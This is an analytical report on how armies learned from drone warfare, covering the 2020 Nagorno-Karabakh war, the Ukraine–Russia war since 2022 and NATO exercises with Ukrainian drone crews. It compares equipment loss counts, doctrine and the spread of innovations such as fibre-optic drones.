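Armenia had built its air defences to fight aircraft and helicopters. Most of its missiles were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, explains that the TB2 could hit the short-range Osa and Strela-10 from farther away than they could hit it. Armenia's longer-range systems, such as the S-300, were better at finding aircraft larger and faster than drones. Only the modern Tor was a real threat to the drones, and Armenia apparently had six for the whole region.

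Armenia also used its air defences badly. It placed many launchers in exposed, fixed positions, and its systems shared too little data for one to detect a drone and another to shoot it down. It also sent Tor missile systems out alone. Azerbaijani operators watched one from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove into a garage, then struck it with several loitering munitions.

Judging by how Armenian units fought, their commanders expected fortified lines in the mountains to slow an attack while artillery and armoured reserves came up to defeat it. The plan depended on being able to move the reserves forward. On the fourth day Armenia launched its largest counterattack, and drones found its tanks and guns moving in the open with little protection.

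Armenia had drawn some of this confidence from its own four days of skirmishing in July 2020, after which an Armenian major-general boasted that the army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli-made attack drones. Loitering munitions have to fly close to their targets, where even ordinary anti-aircraft guns may hit them. The TB2, which Azerbaijan had not used in July, could attack from farther away. Hecht offers another explanation, that Azerbaijan had used its drones sparingly in July and Armenia mistook this for success. Either way, the July fighting had not tested Armenia's defences against the hardest part of the drone threat.

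Analysts disagree about whether better camouflage and dispersal could have saved the Armenian units. Calcara and colleagues and CSIS both criticise Armenian troops for bunching together and moving in daylight. Hecht is more doubtful, noting that much of the ground offered little cover, that drone cameras found some vehicles under trees and nets, and that troops who stay hidden cannot counterattack. Spreading out also matters less against guided weapons, which aim at one vehicle at a time. Hecht recommends air defence that moves with each company or battalion.

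Electronic warfare did work for a while. Russian-made Polye-21 jammers disrupted Azerbaijani drones, but only for four days.

### Counting the losses

The best-known count of equipment losses comes from Oryx (2020), a website whose researchers list a vehicle or weapon only when a photograph or video shows its loss. They record whether it was destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured. They leave out portable missiles and loitering munitions, and they list 11 of Azerbaijan's An-2 decoys without adding them to the country's total.

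| Equipment lost | Armenian side | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 255 | 62 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 82 | 72 |
| Towed and self-propelled artillery | 279 | 0 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 84 | 2 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 39 | 1 |
| Trucks, jeeps and similar vehicles | 737 | 46 |
| All listed equipment | 1,676 | 243 |

The two sides lost nearly equal numbers of infantry fighting vehicles, which suggests hard fighting at the front. The widest gaps are in artillery and trucks, which usually stay farther back, so the table fits RUSI's description well. The total also includes 796 Armenian items, nearly half the list, that Azerbaijan captured, which required troops to reach them on the ground.

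These figures are minimums, and they probably undercount Azerbaijan's losses more than Armenia's. Azerbaijan's drones filmed Armenian losses, while Armenia had few comparable cameras over Azerbaijani troops. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) urged considerable caution when it reproduced an early version of the count on 2 November. That version listed 177 Armenian tanks and 26 Azerbaijani ones. The Armenian figure later rose by 44 percent and the Azerbaijani figure more than doubled, partly because of fighting in the last week of the war and partly because more footage appeared.

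Official claims were less reliable. Azerbaijan had claimed 61 Armenian air defence targets by 7 October, but cut the total to 27 two days later. Its president's final figure was 73.

Hecht used the Oryx list to work out how much the drones had destroyed, and found 563 confirmed kills, or about 13 a day over 44 days. Applying the drones' share of the filmed losses to all the destruction Azerbaijan claimed raises the figure to about 22 a day. Losses at that rate could badly hurt a small army, but they do not suggest that drones attacked in overwhelming numbers.

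### Did drones decide the war?

Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile defence expert whom Hecht quotes, makes the boldest case for drones, writing that they "obliterated" Armenia's air defences, wore down its army and let Azerbaijani troops move in. European Security & Defence (2021) also treats the opening two weeks as decisive, but credits Azerbaijan's combined use of land, air, space and cyber operations to gain control of the sky.

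Calcara and colleagues used the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test whether drones had transformed war. If they had, the researchers reasoned, drones should get past air defences, help weaker sides against stronger ones, and make close combat unnecessary. Drones did get through in Karabakh, but some of the same models had suffered heavy losses to air defences elsewhere. The difference was that Armenia lacked a network of modern air defences and used poor tactics. Drones also helped the richer side, Azerbaijan, and Armenia turned to ballistic missiles when it was losing.

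Their best evidence on close combat is the battle for Shusha, the city whose loss led Armenia to accept the truce. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach it. Fog then kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour, and the Azerbaijanis fought in the streets with portable missiles and rocket-propelled grenades, supported by artillery. Azerbaijan's losses in the war were also too high for an army that had merely followed its drones forward. It admitted to 2,783 soldiers killed, AP reported in December 2020, when Armenia's count stood at 2,718.

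Erickson (2021), in *The 44-Day War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, credits joint planning and years of Turkish assistance for Azerbaijan's victory. *Technological determinism or strategic advantage?* compares the 2020 war with the one in the early 1990s and finds that the important differences were in politics, diplomacy and military forecasting.

The sceptics do not show that drones were unimportant. Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have succeeded as it did without them, but that they did not win the war alone. Whether drones helped a weaker side is also a narrow test of their importance. Azerbaijan was stronger than Armenia, but it had no air force able to strike deep behind the front against working air defences. Drones gave it a cheap substitute, which RUSI and Hecht both consider the war's most important result.

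### The TB2 in Ukraine

Ukraine had TB2s when Russia invaded in February 2022, and they faced a much stronger opponent. In the first weeks they destroyed Russian vehicles and air defence launchers in columns that had pushed ahead without proper cover. In May they hit boats and air defences around Snake Island in the Black Sea. By summer Russia had organised its air defences and jamming along a more settled front, and Ukraine was using its TB2s much more cautiously, often for reconnaissance from a distance. In July, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argued in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* that enthusiasts had paid too little attention to how vulnerable such drones are.

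This is strong evidence against the idea that the TB2 itself decided the war in Karabakh. The aircraft changed little between March and August 2022, but the defences it faced were different.

The TB2's record in Ukraine supports the sceptics' theory less than it seems to. Russia had plenty of modern air defences in February 2022, so the theory can explain the TB2's early success only if Russian crews used those defences badly. That is plausible, but skill can explain almost any result after the event. A stricter test would require rating the defenders' skill before the fighting starts.

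### What other armies took from the war

In May 2021, six months after the truce, Poland ordered 24 TB2s, the first NATO member other than Turkey to do so. The Polish defence minister pointed to the aircraft's record in recent wars, so Karabakh was one reason among several. Ukraine had bought its first TB2s before 2020. Calcara and colleagues quote analysts who thought, before the invasion, that such wars had convinced Ukraine it must invest heavily in drones to offset Russia's superiority.

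The war prompted the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies to warn in 2021 that Germany's forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against an opponent with Azerbaijan's drones. Germany had retired its mobile anti-aircraft guns about a decade earlier, and it did not order a new system, the Skyranger, until 2024, after two years of war in Ukraine. Germany often buys weapons slowly, so this delay does not prove that it missed the lesson.

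Other writers drew a wide range of lessons. The Australian analyst Marcus Hellyer thought the war confirmed that guided weapons were central to modern fighting. Whelan, in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, asked in a Royal Air Force journal whether it was a revolution or a reminder of the importance of controlling the air. Jack Watling of RUSI, in *Jack Watling on the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (2020), argued that armies should spend on the air defences around the tank instead of blaming the tank. These views may all be right, but a war with this many lessons gives every service evidence to cite in its favour.

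### Why equipment is easier to copy

Drones became the main story partly because they filmed their own strikes. Kofman and Nersisyan pointed out that many other weapons do not, so someone following the war on social media would see far more of the drones than of the artillery. Azerbaijan also published its hits but not its misses.

Arms statistics are similarly incomplete. SIPRI estimates that Turkey supplied only 2.9 percent of Azerbaijan's major arms imports in 2011–20, but that figure excludes the training, advice and methods Turkey provided, as described above. A government can order a TB2 in months, but it would need many years to copy an officer exchange that began in 1992.

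This makes it likely that observers copy visible equipment more readily than the training and organisation behind it. The cases here fit that explanation but cannot prove it, because they do not show how officials in each country reached their decisions. A country can also acquire equipment and know-how together. *The Turkish "All-Inclusive" Package Of Military Service And The Nagorny Karabakh Case* argues that Turkey offered Azerbaijan a whole set of military services. A buyer that receives only the aircraft still has to close both lags itself.

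### Armenia and the 2023 offensive

Armenia's most visible change after 2020 was also in the weapons it bought. Russia had supplied 94 percent of Armenia's major arms over the previous decade. In 2022 Armenia turned to India for rocket launchers and Akash air defence missiles, but the first Akash systems arrived only after the next war. Changes in how Armenian units trained, hid or moved are much harder to trace.

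Azerbaijan's 2023 victory in Nagorno-Karabakh is poor evidence for either side of the drone debate, because the defenders were isolated, outnumbered and short of supplies before the fighting began. Armenia had withdrawn its own troops by 2023, leaving a local force to defend what remained of the Armenian-held area. Azerbaijan blockaded the area from December 2022 and attacked on 19 September 2023. The defenders agreed to disarm after about a day, and most of the Armenian population fled. An article in Military Strategy Magazine presents the victory as a success for conventional land power and contrasts it with British plans to spend on AI while cutting troop numbers.

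### Lessons that aged badly

Enthusiasts wrongly expected TB2s to keep beating air defences and prematurely announced the end of the tank, which both armies in Ukraine continued to use. Sceptics made mistakes too. Two weeks into the Nagorno-Karabakh war, Kofman and Nersisyan thought its most important lesson might be that impressive tactical successes can fail to produce a breakthrough. On 24 October, Kofman was already describing an Armenian "military calamity" in *Armenia's military position in Nagorno-Karabakh grows precarious* (2020).

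Hecht expected smaller drones to have smaller tactical effects because they carry smaller bombs, and thought engineers should be able to find a way to stop them fairly easily. FPV drones later destroyed many armoured vehicles in Ukraine, and armies are still rewriting their manuals on how to stop them. Calcara and colleagues were more careful about the limits of their evidence. Their study concentrated on drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, so an army that used it to justify ignoring small ones was misapplying it.

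## Learning in combat: Ukraine and Russia since 2022

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, small drones became the main cause of casualties, and neither army had settled doctrine for using them. Dima Putiata joined the Ukrainian military that year. He recalled in NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) that units had no trained operators and might hand a drone to a driver. At first he wanted soldiers to "fight like men" without drones. When he left the military in May 2026, he was a sergeant in charge of 26 drone crews.

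Both armies have learned quickly since 2022, Ukraine mostly through its units, volunteers and small firms, and Russia increasingly through its defence ministry. Both have had trouble passing on what their best units know.

### From jammed radio to fibre-optic cable

The pilot of an FPV drone normally sends commands over one radio link and receives the camera picture over another, so an enemy who jams either can ruin the attack. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that in 2023 most FPV drones used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 crews were using a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover all of it.

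Some engineers got rid of the radio link altogether. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass thread behind it, about as thin as a hair, which carries the pilot's commands out and the picture back. The enemy has no radio signal to jam, and none to warn that the drone is coming. Molloy's account gives dates for most of the steps by which this idea spread:

| Step | When | Time from the first report of Russian use |
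|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian firm builds a fibre-optic drone, but 500 metres of cable costs $1,000 | 2022 | About two years before |
| Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, reports Russian fibre-optic drones at the front | 7 March 2024 | Starting point |
| Ukrainians make a working copy | Mid-March 2024 | One week |
| Russian crews use the drones against Ukrainian supply routes in Kursk | 2024–25 | Within about a year |
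| Manufacturers scale up production of the fibre | 2024–25 | Up to 22 months |
| Drones on both sides typically reach 15 to 25 kilometres | January 2026 | 22 months |

Units worked out how to use fibre-optic drones as they received them. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending one ahead to destroy a jammer so that ordinary FPV drones could follow. Crews also flew fibre-optic drones down stairwells into basements, where a radio link would fail, or landed them near a road to wait for a vehicle. Soldiers targeted by the drones began using shotguns. In the woods of Kursk, a Russian region that Ukrainian troops had entered in 2024, pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable from snagging on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers could shoot some of the drones down.

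Engineers had copied the drone in a week, but Ukraine's general doctrine on using unmanned systems apparently stayed the same for 21 months after Beskrestnov's report. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (December 2025), a booklet from a Swiss organisation that promotes the laws of war, still cited the edition dated 1 January 2024, nine weeks before the report. A general doctrine may not need a passage on cable, and crews may have more detailed instructions.

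Ukraine's external lag was also longer than the one-week copy suggests. Russian crews were already flying these drones in combat, while the Ukrainians had a prototype and no cheap supply of cable. A Ukrainian firm had the idea in 2022 but could not afford to act on it.

Other equipment changes at different speeds. Molloy reports that makers of Ukraine's long-range strike drones need four to six weeks for a major modification, so the six-week cycle in the earlier counter-drone manual example is realistic for these drones.

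### Ukraine's workshops and state programmes

Many changes in Ukraine begin inside a brigade. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk 2026), by a former Ukrainian defence minister, describes units that have their own repair shops, stocks of parts and sometimes small research teams. Drone pilots often help to modify their drones. If a change works, other units hear about it through friends, messaging groups and volunteers. Manufacturers also keep in constant contact with units. By Molloy's count, the number of manufacturers has grown from seven in 2022 to more than 500 in 2025.

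The battle-management system Delta also developed from the bottom up, as military technologists and volunteers began adapting ideas about networked warfare after Russia's first attack on Ukraine in 2014. Delta combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and soldiers' reports in a shared picture of the battlefield. A crew can find a target that someone else has reported and attack it within minutes. Zagorodnyuk argues that much of the precision that observers attribute to the drones comes from this shared picture.

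Ukraine's government added programmes that help good ideas spread. Brave1, a state platform for defence technology, can get civilian products such as drones and image-recognition software into combat within weeks, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026). In July 2025 it also invited foreign manufacturers to test weapons at the front.

Under another programme, the Army of Drones Bonus, units earn points for confirmed strikes and exchange them for equipment. The government runs the scheme, but units choose the equipment, so makers have a reason to please drone operators. In the scheme's 2025 data, the Vampire, a heavy drone that drops bombs, was the most effective strike weapon. However, rewarding confirmed strikes may make some useful work less visible. One of Molloy's interviewees called laying mines by drone a critical job that people rarely discuss, and a minefield that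 deters the enemy may leave no strike to film.

In 2024 Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces, which its Ministry of Defence calls the world's first military branch of its kind. Senior leaders made the decision, but many of the units had developed at the front. In December 2024 Robert Brovdi, a well-known drone commander, announced that his regiment would become a brigade, according to *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS. Brovdi now commands the branch.

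One drawback of a separate branch is that the corps commanders responsible for the front line usually do not command the units it sends to support the ground forces. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes friction over who controls which depth of the battlefield. As a result, even a competent infantry brigade and drone regiment can get in each other's way.

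### Russia's move to central control

Russia's drone units also formed from the bottom up. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* describes detachments whose soldiers flew drones in addition to other duties, such as medical work or assaults. Different volunteer groups trained these soldiers, and some units had far more equipment than others.

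Andrey Belousov, who became defence minister in 2024, chose central control. On 2 August 2024 he set up the Rubikon centre to do research, buy equipment, train crews and fight. Rubikon could take the best crews from front-line units and paid them as much as special operations troops, according to Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia's Rubikon Center*. Its research staff include groups for computer vision and for taking captured equipment apart. *Кошмар Украины* ("Ukraine's Nightmare"), a Russian state television report by Mamrov, says the centre also collects soldiers' accounts of new enemy tactics.

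Rob Lee, an analyst and former US Marine, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that Rubikon was the main Russian strike drone unit in Kursk and that Ukraine could not supply its troops there normally. He considered such units a key reason Russia retook almost all of the region in early 2025.

The ministry then built a branch around the same idea. Belousov announced Russia's own Unmanned Systems Forces in December 2024, and an officer declared them formally established in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) lists central command, central supply and the development of tactics among their aims. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put their strength at 101,000 and said Russia planned to reach 165,500 by the end of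 the year.

Russian field commanders experiment as well. In the summer of 2025 the 2nd Combined Arms Army, which held 32 kilometres of front, stopped limiting each regiment's drones to that regiment's own area. It divided the front into 18 sectors in two belts. Crews in the nearer belt attacked anything within five kilometres of the Ukrainian front line. Those in the second hunted for supplies five to ten kilometres behind it, with an allowance of 560 drones a day. Rubikon detachments worked farther back.

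By the end of that summer, the group of forces to which this army belonged had spread the method along its whole front, with 60 sectors, which it then cut to 54 as it learned. Other Russian armies tried their own versions. The name, Drone Line, matched that of an earlier Ukrainian programme. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ukraine usually innovates first, and Russia copies the innovation and often scales it up more effectively.

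Fibre-optic drones fit only the second half of that pattern, since Russia fielded them first. The Drone Line also fits poorly with the view in CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* that Russian military institutions treat delegation and initiative as threats. At least three Russian armies tried the method with different numbers of sectors, so their commanders evidently had some room to decide. However, a centralised army can let generals experiment while giving sergeants little chance to do so.

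Russia's best-known drone programme, the Lancet loitering munition, came from industry. The company ZALA makes the Lancet, which costs about $30,000 to $35,000. A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target, for example a gun that has just fired, and a Lancet crew attacks it. Ruzic writes that ZALA's engineers respond within weeks when operators report a problem such as short range. Open-source researchers recorded roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. Russia claimed that 77.7 percent hit their targets.

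That rate is probably too high, because Russia has an incentive to release footage of its hits, as Azerbaijan did in 2020, while a Lancet that crashes in a field may leave no record. Molloy describes a Lancet that narrowly missed a Ukrainian rocket launcher near Avdiivka in June 2023, after a missile had missed the same vehicle. Ukrainian gunners now move immediately after firing in case a Lancet is overhead.

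Ruzic argues that sanctions and scarcity pushed Russia towards cheap weapons that it could improve quickly, while Western rules on testing and approval slowed better-funded armies. The Lancet drone is a good example of such a weapon, but one success is not enough evidence that scarcity helped Russia more than it hurt. Ruzic accepts that a shortage of technology or talent can also weaken a force.

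### A wider and emptier front

Ukraine's Drone Line programme, which it expanded from late 2024, aimed to push the "kill zone" from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. The kill zone is the area where drones are likely to see and strike anything that moves. In June 2026 *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (2026), a Jamestown Foundation article, put its reach at up to 25 kilometres, and by October NPR described a band 16 to 32 kilometres (10 to 20 miles) wide on either side of the line. These estimates may not measure the same thing, but the zone has clearly widened. RBC-Ukraine's *New phase of war* (2026) quotes Syrskyi attributing the widening directly to what drones can now do.

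Soldiers have responded by spreading out and hiding. Lee told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front, in underground positions of two to four people. They mostly act as lookouts, telling drone crews behind them where Russian troops are. A Ukrainian officer described a group that took four hours to walk one kilometre because it had to hide whenever it heard a drone. Darkness does not help much because thermal cameras pick up body heat.

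Russia has largely replaced attacks in large formations with small assault groups, often a handful of soldiers, who use cover to creep forward. These groups are hard to spot and make poor artillery targets, and Zagorodnyuk thinks they would also trouble NATO armies trained to destroy massed troops.

Reliance on drones has made weather more important. In November 2025, Russian vehicles attacked Pokrovsk during several days of fog, which hid them from Ukrainian drones. On 13 November 2026, when Russian troops attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 soldiers hit, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

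Supply had to change too. Some Ukrainian brigades have teams that use heavy drones to fly ammunition, food and water to the front at night, in loads of about 15 kilograms. Both armies also attack each other's supply lines at greater depth. Ukraine uses "mid-strike" drones against depots, command posts and air defences 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. In 2026 Russia assigned Rubikon to counter these attacks over occupied Ukraine, and a new brigade to counter them over Russian border regions.

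Defence against drones took longer to learn. Around 2023 a Ukrainian instructor suggested using small drones to bring down other drones, which soldiers thought impossible. In February 2024 a Ukrainian crew destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV for the first time. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and early in 2026 its forces were receiving an average of 1,500 FPV interceptors a day. The first success came roughly a year after the suggestion, and large-scale supply followed about two years later.

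Interceptor drone crews depend on radar. One team watches the radar and guides the pilot towards the target, and the pilot finishes the attack by camera. Without radar, operators struggle to find a distant drone in darkness or fog. Since March 2026 Ukrainian pilots have also flown interceptors remotely, and the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says they can do so from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. An interceptor costs $1,000 to $5,000, while an air defence missile costs hundreds of thousands or millions. Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade, which flies interceptors and has an interest in their reputation, credits them with one in three of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine.

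### How many drones, and how much damage

According to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and the industry made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Zagorodnyuk puts total output for 2025 at about 4 million, so even friendly sources disagree. Estimates for 2026 differ more: President Volodymyr Zelensky expects 10 million, while Matlack and Gill expected seven million in *Teaching Humans in the Loop* (2026), a London School of Economics study of Ukrainian drone training. Some of the gap may come from counting different kinds of drone or from when in the year each estimate appeared.

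Brovdi reported that his branch hit 20,002 Russian soldiers in November 2026 and 50,266 over the autumn. According to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026), staff used Delta to check the strikes. Syrskyi's estimate of equipment losses comes from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*.

| Measure | Figure | Who gives it |
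|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone output, 2026 | 10 million | Zelensky |
| Ukrainian drone output, 2026 | 7 million | Matlack and Gill |
| Russian drone output, 2026 | More than 7 million | NPR |
| Drones' share of Russian casualties | About 80% | Molloy |
| Drones' share of enemy casualties | Over 80% | Zagorodnyuk |
| Drones' share of Russian equipment losses | 60–70% | Molloy |
| Drones' share of all equipment losses | Up to 70% | Syrskyi |
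| Russian soldiers hit by Ukraine's drone branch, November 2026 | 20,002 | Brovdi |
| Lancet hit rate to mid-2024 | 77.7% | Russia |
| Shahed-type attack drones intercepted, May 2026 | 92% | Molloy |

The estimates of casualties and equipment losses agree closely, but they are not independent, because they rely largely on reports from Ukraine's forces. As in Karabakh, drones also film their own strikes, which increases the share of losses attributed to them. Brovdi's figure rose by almost half between September and November. His crews may have improved, but Russia may also have attacked more, and soldiers are easier to see once the leaves have fallen.

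Drones' share of losses also doesn't count the drones that miss. Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, ten times the number of soldiers that Brovdi's branch hit in its best month of autumn 2026. Dividing one figure by the other does not give a hit rate, because they cover different years and units, and many drones only watch, carry supplies or attack vehicles. But the figures suggest that a great many attack drones fail to hit anyone, and that an army copying Ukraine would need very large numbers of them.

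### What software does and what people decide

A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, despite jamming. Terminal guidance is the other way to counter jamming near the target, and because it needs no cable, the drone can carry more explosive.

The best-known example is the Bumblebee, a drone funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which Ukrainian forces were using by early 2025. By that spring it had made more than 1,000 combat flights, and thousands more followed, according to Ruzic. Russian specialists who took captured Bumblebees apart praised the quality of the components. The number of flights shows that units were willing to use the drone, but not how often its software hit the right target or whether a pilot could have done as well.

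Geneva Call's booklet for Ukrainian readers defines autonomy much more strictly. To count as autonomous, a system must be able to find, identify, select and strike targets without further human involvement once activated. Terminal guidance towards a target the pilot has picked does not qualify.

Analysts disagree about how many weapons are fully autonomous. Ruzic writes that Russian software for selecting targets works without meaningful human review. Zagorodnyuk considers fully autonomous weapons immature and says they often perform worse in battle than expected. The organisation of Russian units supports Zagorodnyuk for now. Each Lancet-type crew at Rubikon has seven people, including reconnaissance pilots and munition operators, and Russia would hardly need so many if the software chose targets unaided. The crews' presence does not show how carefully they check the software's suggestions,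 though.

Ukrainian crews still decide where to fly, what to attack and usually when to strike. For long-range attacks, planners study terrain and altitude to find a safe corridor, and one manufacturer told Molloy that these tactics matter more than the drone. Interceptor makers are working towards full autonomy, but a Ukrainian operator said they were "not there yet". Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability.

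Better communications have meanwhile extended human control. Early in 2026 Russian pilots were steering long-range drones by live video over Starlink, a commercial satellite network, until Ukraine restricted their access in February. Remotely controlled interceptors work in a similar way. Software may eventually take over more of these jobs, and Fedorov looks forward to robots doing all the fighting. Until then, an army that buys Ukrainian-style drones also needs many skilled pilots.

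### Why artillery and infantry remain

Ukraine still needs soldiers on the ground because, as Molloy points out, a drone cannot hold a trench. Small quadcopters flying over Russian positions let Ukrainian gunners correct their aim in real time, so they may need only a few shells where they once used dozens.

The high share of casualties from drones partly reflects shortages. Ukraine turned to FPV drones when it was short of shells, and it has relied on them more because it is short of infantry. An army with plenty of both might use drones less, and they would then cause a smaller share of casualties.

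Zagorodnyuk argues that drones in Ukraine have changed the balance between weapons and the way armies organise themselves, as earlier revolutions in warfare did. He accepts that Ukraine depends on many other weapons, but points out that those revolutions did not abolish older weapons either. Large armoured attacks have become rare because drones detect the vehicles gathering, and he thinks doctrine that expects such attacks to work is already out of date.

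The fighting around Pokrovsk in 2025 supports parts of both arguments. Russia concentrated its best drone units there and took most of the city, partly by cutting off supplies to some Ukrainian positions. It still had to send infantry to take the ground, and it did not break through. Ukraine stopped a deeper advance by sending in assault regiments and special forces.

### Where combat learning breaks down

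Ukrainians complain of a "zoo of drones". The country has hundreds of manufacturers, so units use many models that differ in parts, software and the training they require. One operator told Molloy that a single brigade was using 14 kinds of interceptor. This variety helps people find good designs but makes it hard to write a common drill. Manufacturers have begun to use shared modules and common standards, which should reduce the problem. Most manufacturers still depend on China for parts such as motors and magnets.

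Knowledge also spreads unevenly, because improvements passed between friends reach well-connected brigades first and may never reach weaker ones. The army knows this, and Ukrinform's *Syrskyi holds meeting with commanders of unmanned systems units* reports that Syrskyi brought together people from more than 100 units and headquarters to share their methods. Such a large meeting helps, but the methods shared there can soon be out of date because tactics can change weekly.

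Ukraine has also revised its guidance on learning lessons. In May 2025 the Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Інструкція з вивчення та впровадження досвіду в Сухопутних військах Збройних Сил України* (2025), an instruction on studying and applying experience, replaced an edition issued 20 months earlier, in September 2023. A month later the General Staff of the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Doctrine on the Study and Implementation of Lessons* (2025) replaced one issued five years earlier, in June 2020. The first interval is almost the same as the 21 months between the last two editions of the US Army's counter-drone manual, and the second matches the average for the US Army's operations manual. The comparison is loose because the Ukrainian documents cover how to collect lessons, not drone tactics. Even so, an army that can modify a drone in days does not necessarily produce manuals faster than an army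 at peace.

Russia has the opposite problem. Its central system can spread a method across a whole front in a few months, but the skilled people who make it work are scarce. Rubikon grew from about 1,450 people in spring 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), by Lee and Putiata, finds that this growth has lowered the quality of its recruits. When Rubikon's commander moved to another drone brigade, about 600 specialists went with him. Rubikon still takes crews from front-line brigades, which leaves them with fewer good pilots for their own reconnaissance and fire support. Ukraine made the same mistake when it built its own large drone units.

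Russia has gained ground despite its quality problems. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* describes a growing belief in Ukraine that it has lost its early advantage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute more cautiously concludes that Russia narrowed the gap in 2025. Russia has shortened its external lag by concentrating skill in a few units, which may not be able to teach the rest of the force.

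Other countries would have trouble copying either system. Ruzic argues that Ukraine can adapt quickly because it is fighting for its survival. Charities such as Come Back Alive can raise money for a unit within days, soldiers accept equipment that a peacetime inspector would reject, and developers get reports from the front immediately. Ruzic thinks other armies can borrow particular practices, such as placing engineers with units, but cannot reproduce the conditions that make the whole system work.

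Some lessons also depend on geography. The front in Ukraine has hardly moved for years, so crews can learn their sector and build up supplies of drones and jammers. An army fighting across islands or from ships would face greater distances, and its drones might need protection from salt water or ice. Molloy therefore urges Australia to adapt Ukrainian lessons rather than copy them. One interviewee suggested that an army at peace buy the drones an enemy is likely to use and have the opposing side in exercises fly them against its troops.

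## Learning from exercises and manuals: the United States, its allies and China

In 2025 and 2026, several NATO armies invited Ukrainian drone crews to exercises to play the part of the Russian crews the Ukrainians normally face. Short of war with Russia, these exercises are the nearest thing to a direct measurement of external lag, or how far an army is behind its rival.

### Combined Resolve

The US exercise Combined Resolve ran from 9 April to 10 May 2026, according to Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile. About 3,500 American soldiers took part at Hohenfels, a hilly training area in southern Germany. Most belonged to the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, which fights with tanks and Bradley infantry fighting vehicles. *Training to Win at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center*, an Army account (Preston, 2026), describes the exercise as the brigade's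 final event after a nine-month deployment in Poland, Lithuania and Estonia.

A resident battalion plays the enemy at Hohenfels, and this time Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Regiment, which some accounts call a brigade, reinforced it. LB.ua's *412th Nemesis Regiment soldiers defeat US troops* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how dust from American vehicles gave them away to reconnaissance drones, which were followed by bomb-dropping drones and then FPV drones. Such exercises rarely use live munitions, so a drone scored a hit by hovering over a vehicle or flying as close to it as possible. The Ukrainians did this so quickly that controllers had to send the vehicles back into play as "new units".

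Andreasen (2026) writes in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan* that the Ukrainians found moving vehicles within minutes and that the whole brigade was lost in the simulation. The brigade had standard jamming and counter-drone equipment, and the organisers had limited what the Ukrainians could do. Andreasen coordinated the Ukrainians' participation, expected the Americans to lose badly and hoped the result would make the Army field drones faster, so the account is hardly neutral, but the US officials whom the newspaper cited agreed on the main result.

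In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*, Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company in the brigade, disputed the newspaper's account. His company entered the training area through the only gate, with Ukrainian drones already overhead. It lacked the counter-drone equipment it wanted, but within hours it had spread out, hidden its Bradleys under heavy trees and begun to check how its positions looked from above. It then left the roads, which the drones watched, and drove through gullies with slopes of up to 40 degrees.

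The company still lost Bradleys and tanks, but Watson concluded that armour had kept the crews mobile and protected, and that the drone operators were a weak point. "The skies cleared up" when the company went after them.

An Army representative told the Journal that units improved over the two-week exercise as they learned to disperse, camouflage themselves and use electronic warfare. That is probably true, but the exercise is a poor test of how much they improved, because the Ukrainians who had been hunting Watson's formation changed sides on the sixth day, when it went on the attack. After that, the Americans had expert help and faced weaker opposition.

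The same representative said that the Army's new mobile brigades, with the latest equipment and tactics, had done significantly better. Watson's brigade was not in the programme that gives selected units new equipment early. The US Army's external lag therefore varies between brigades, and one may be much further behind than another.

### Hedgehog and an exercise in Sweden

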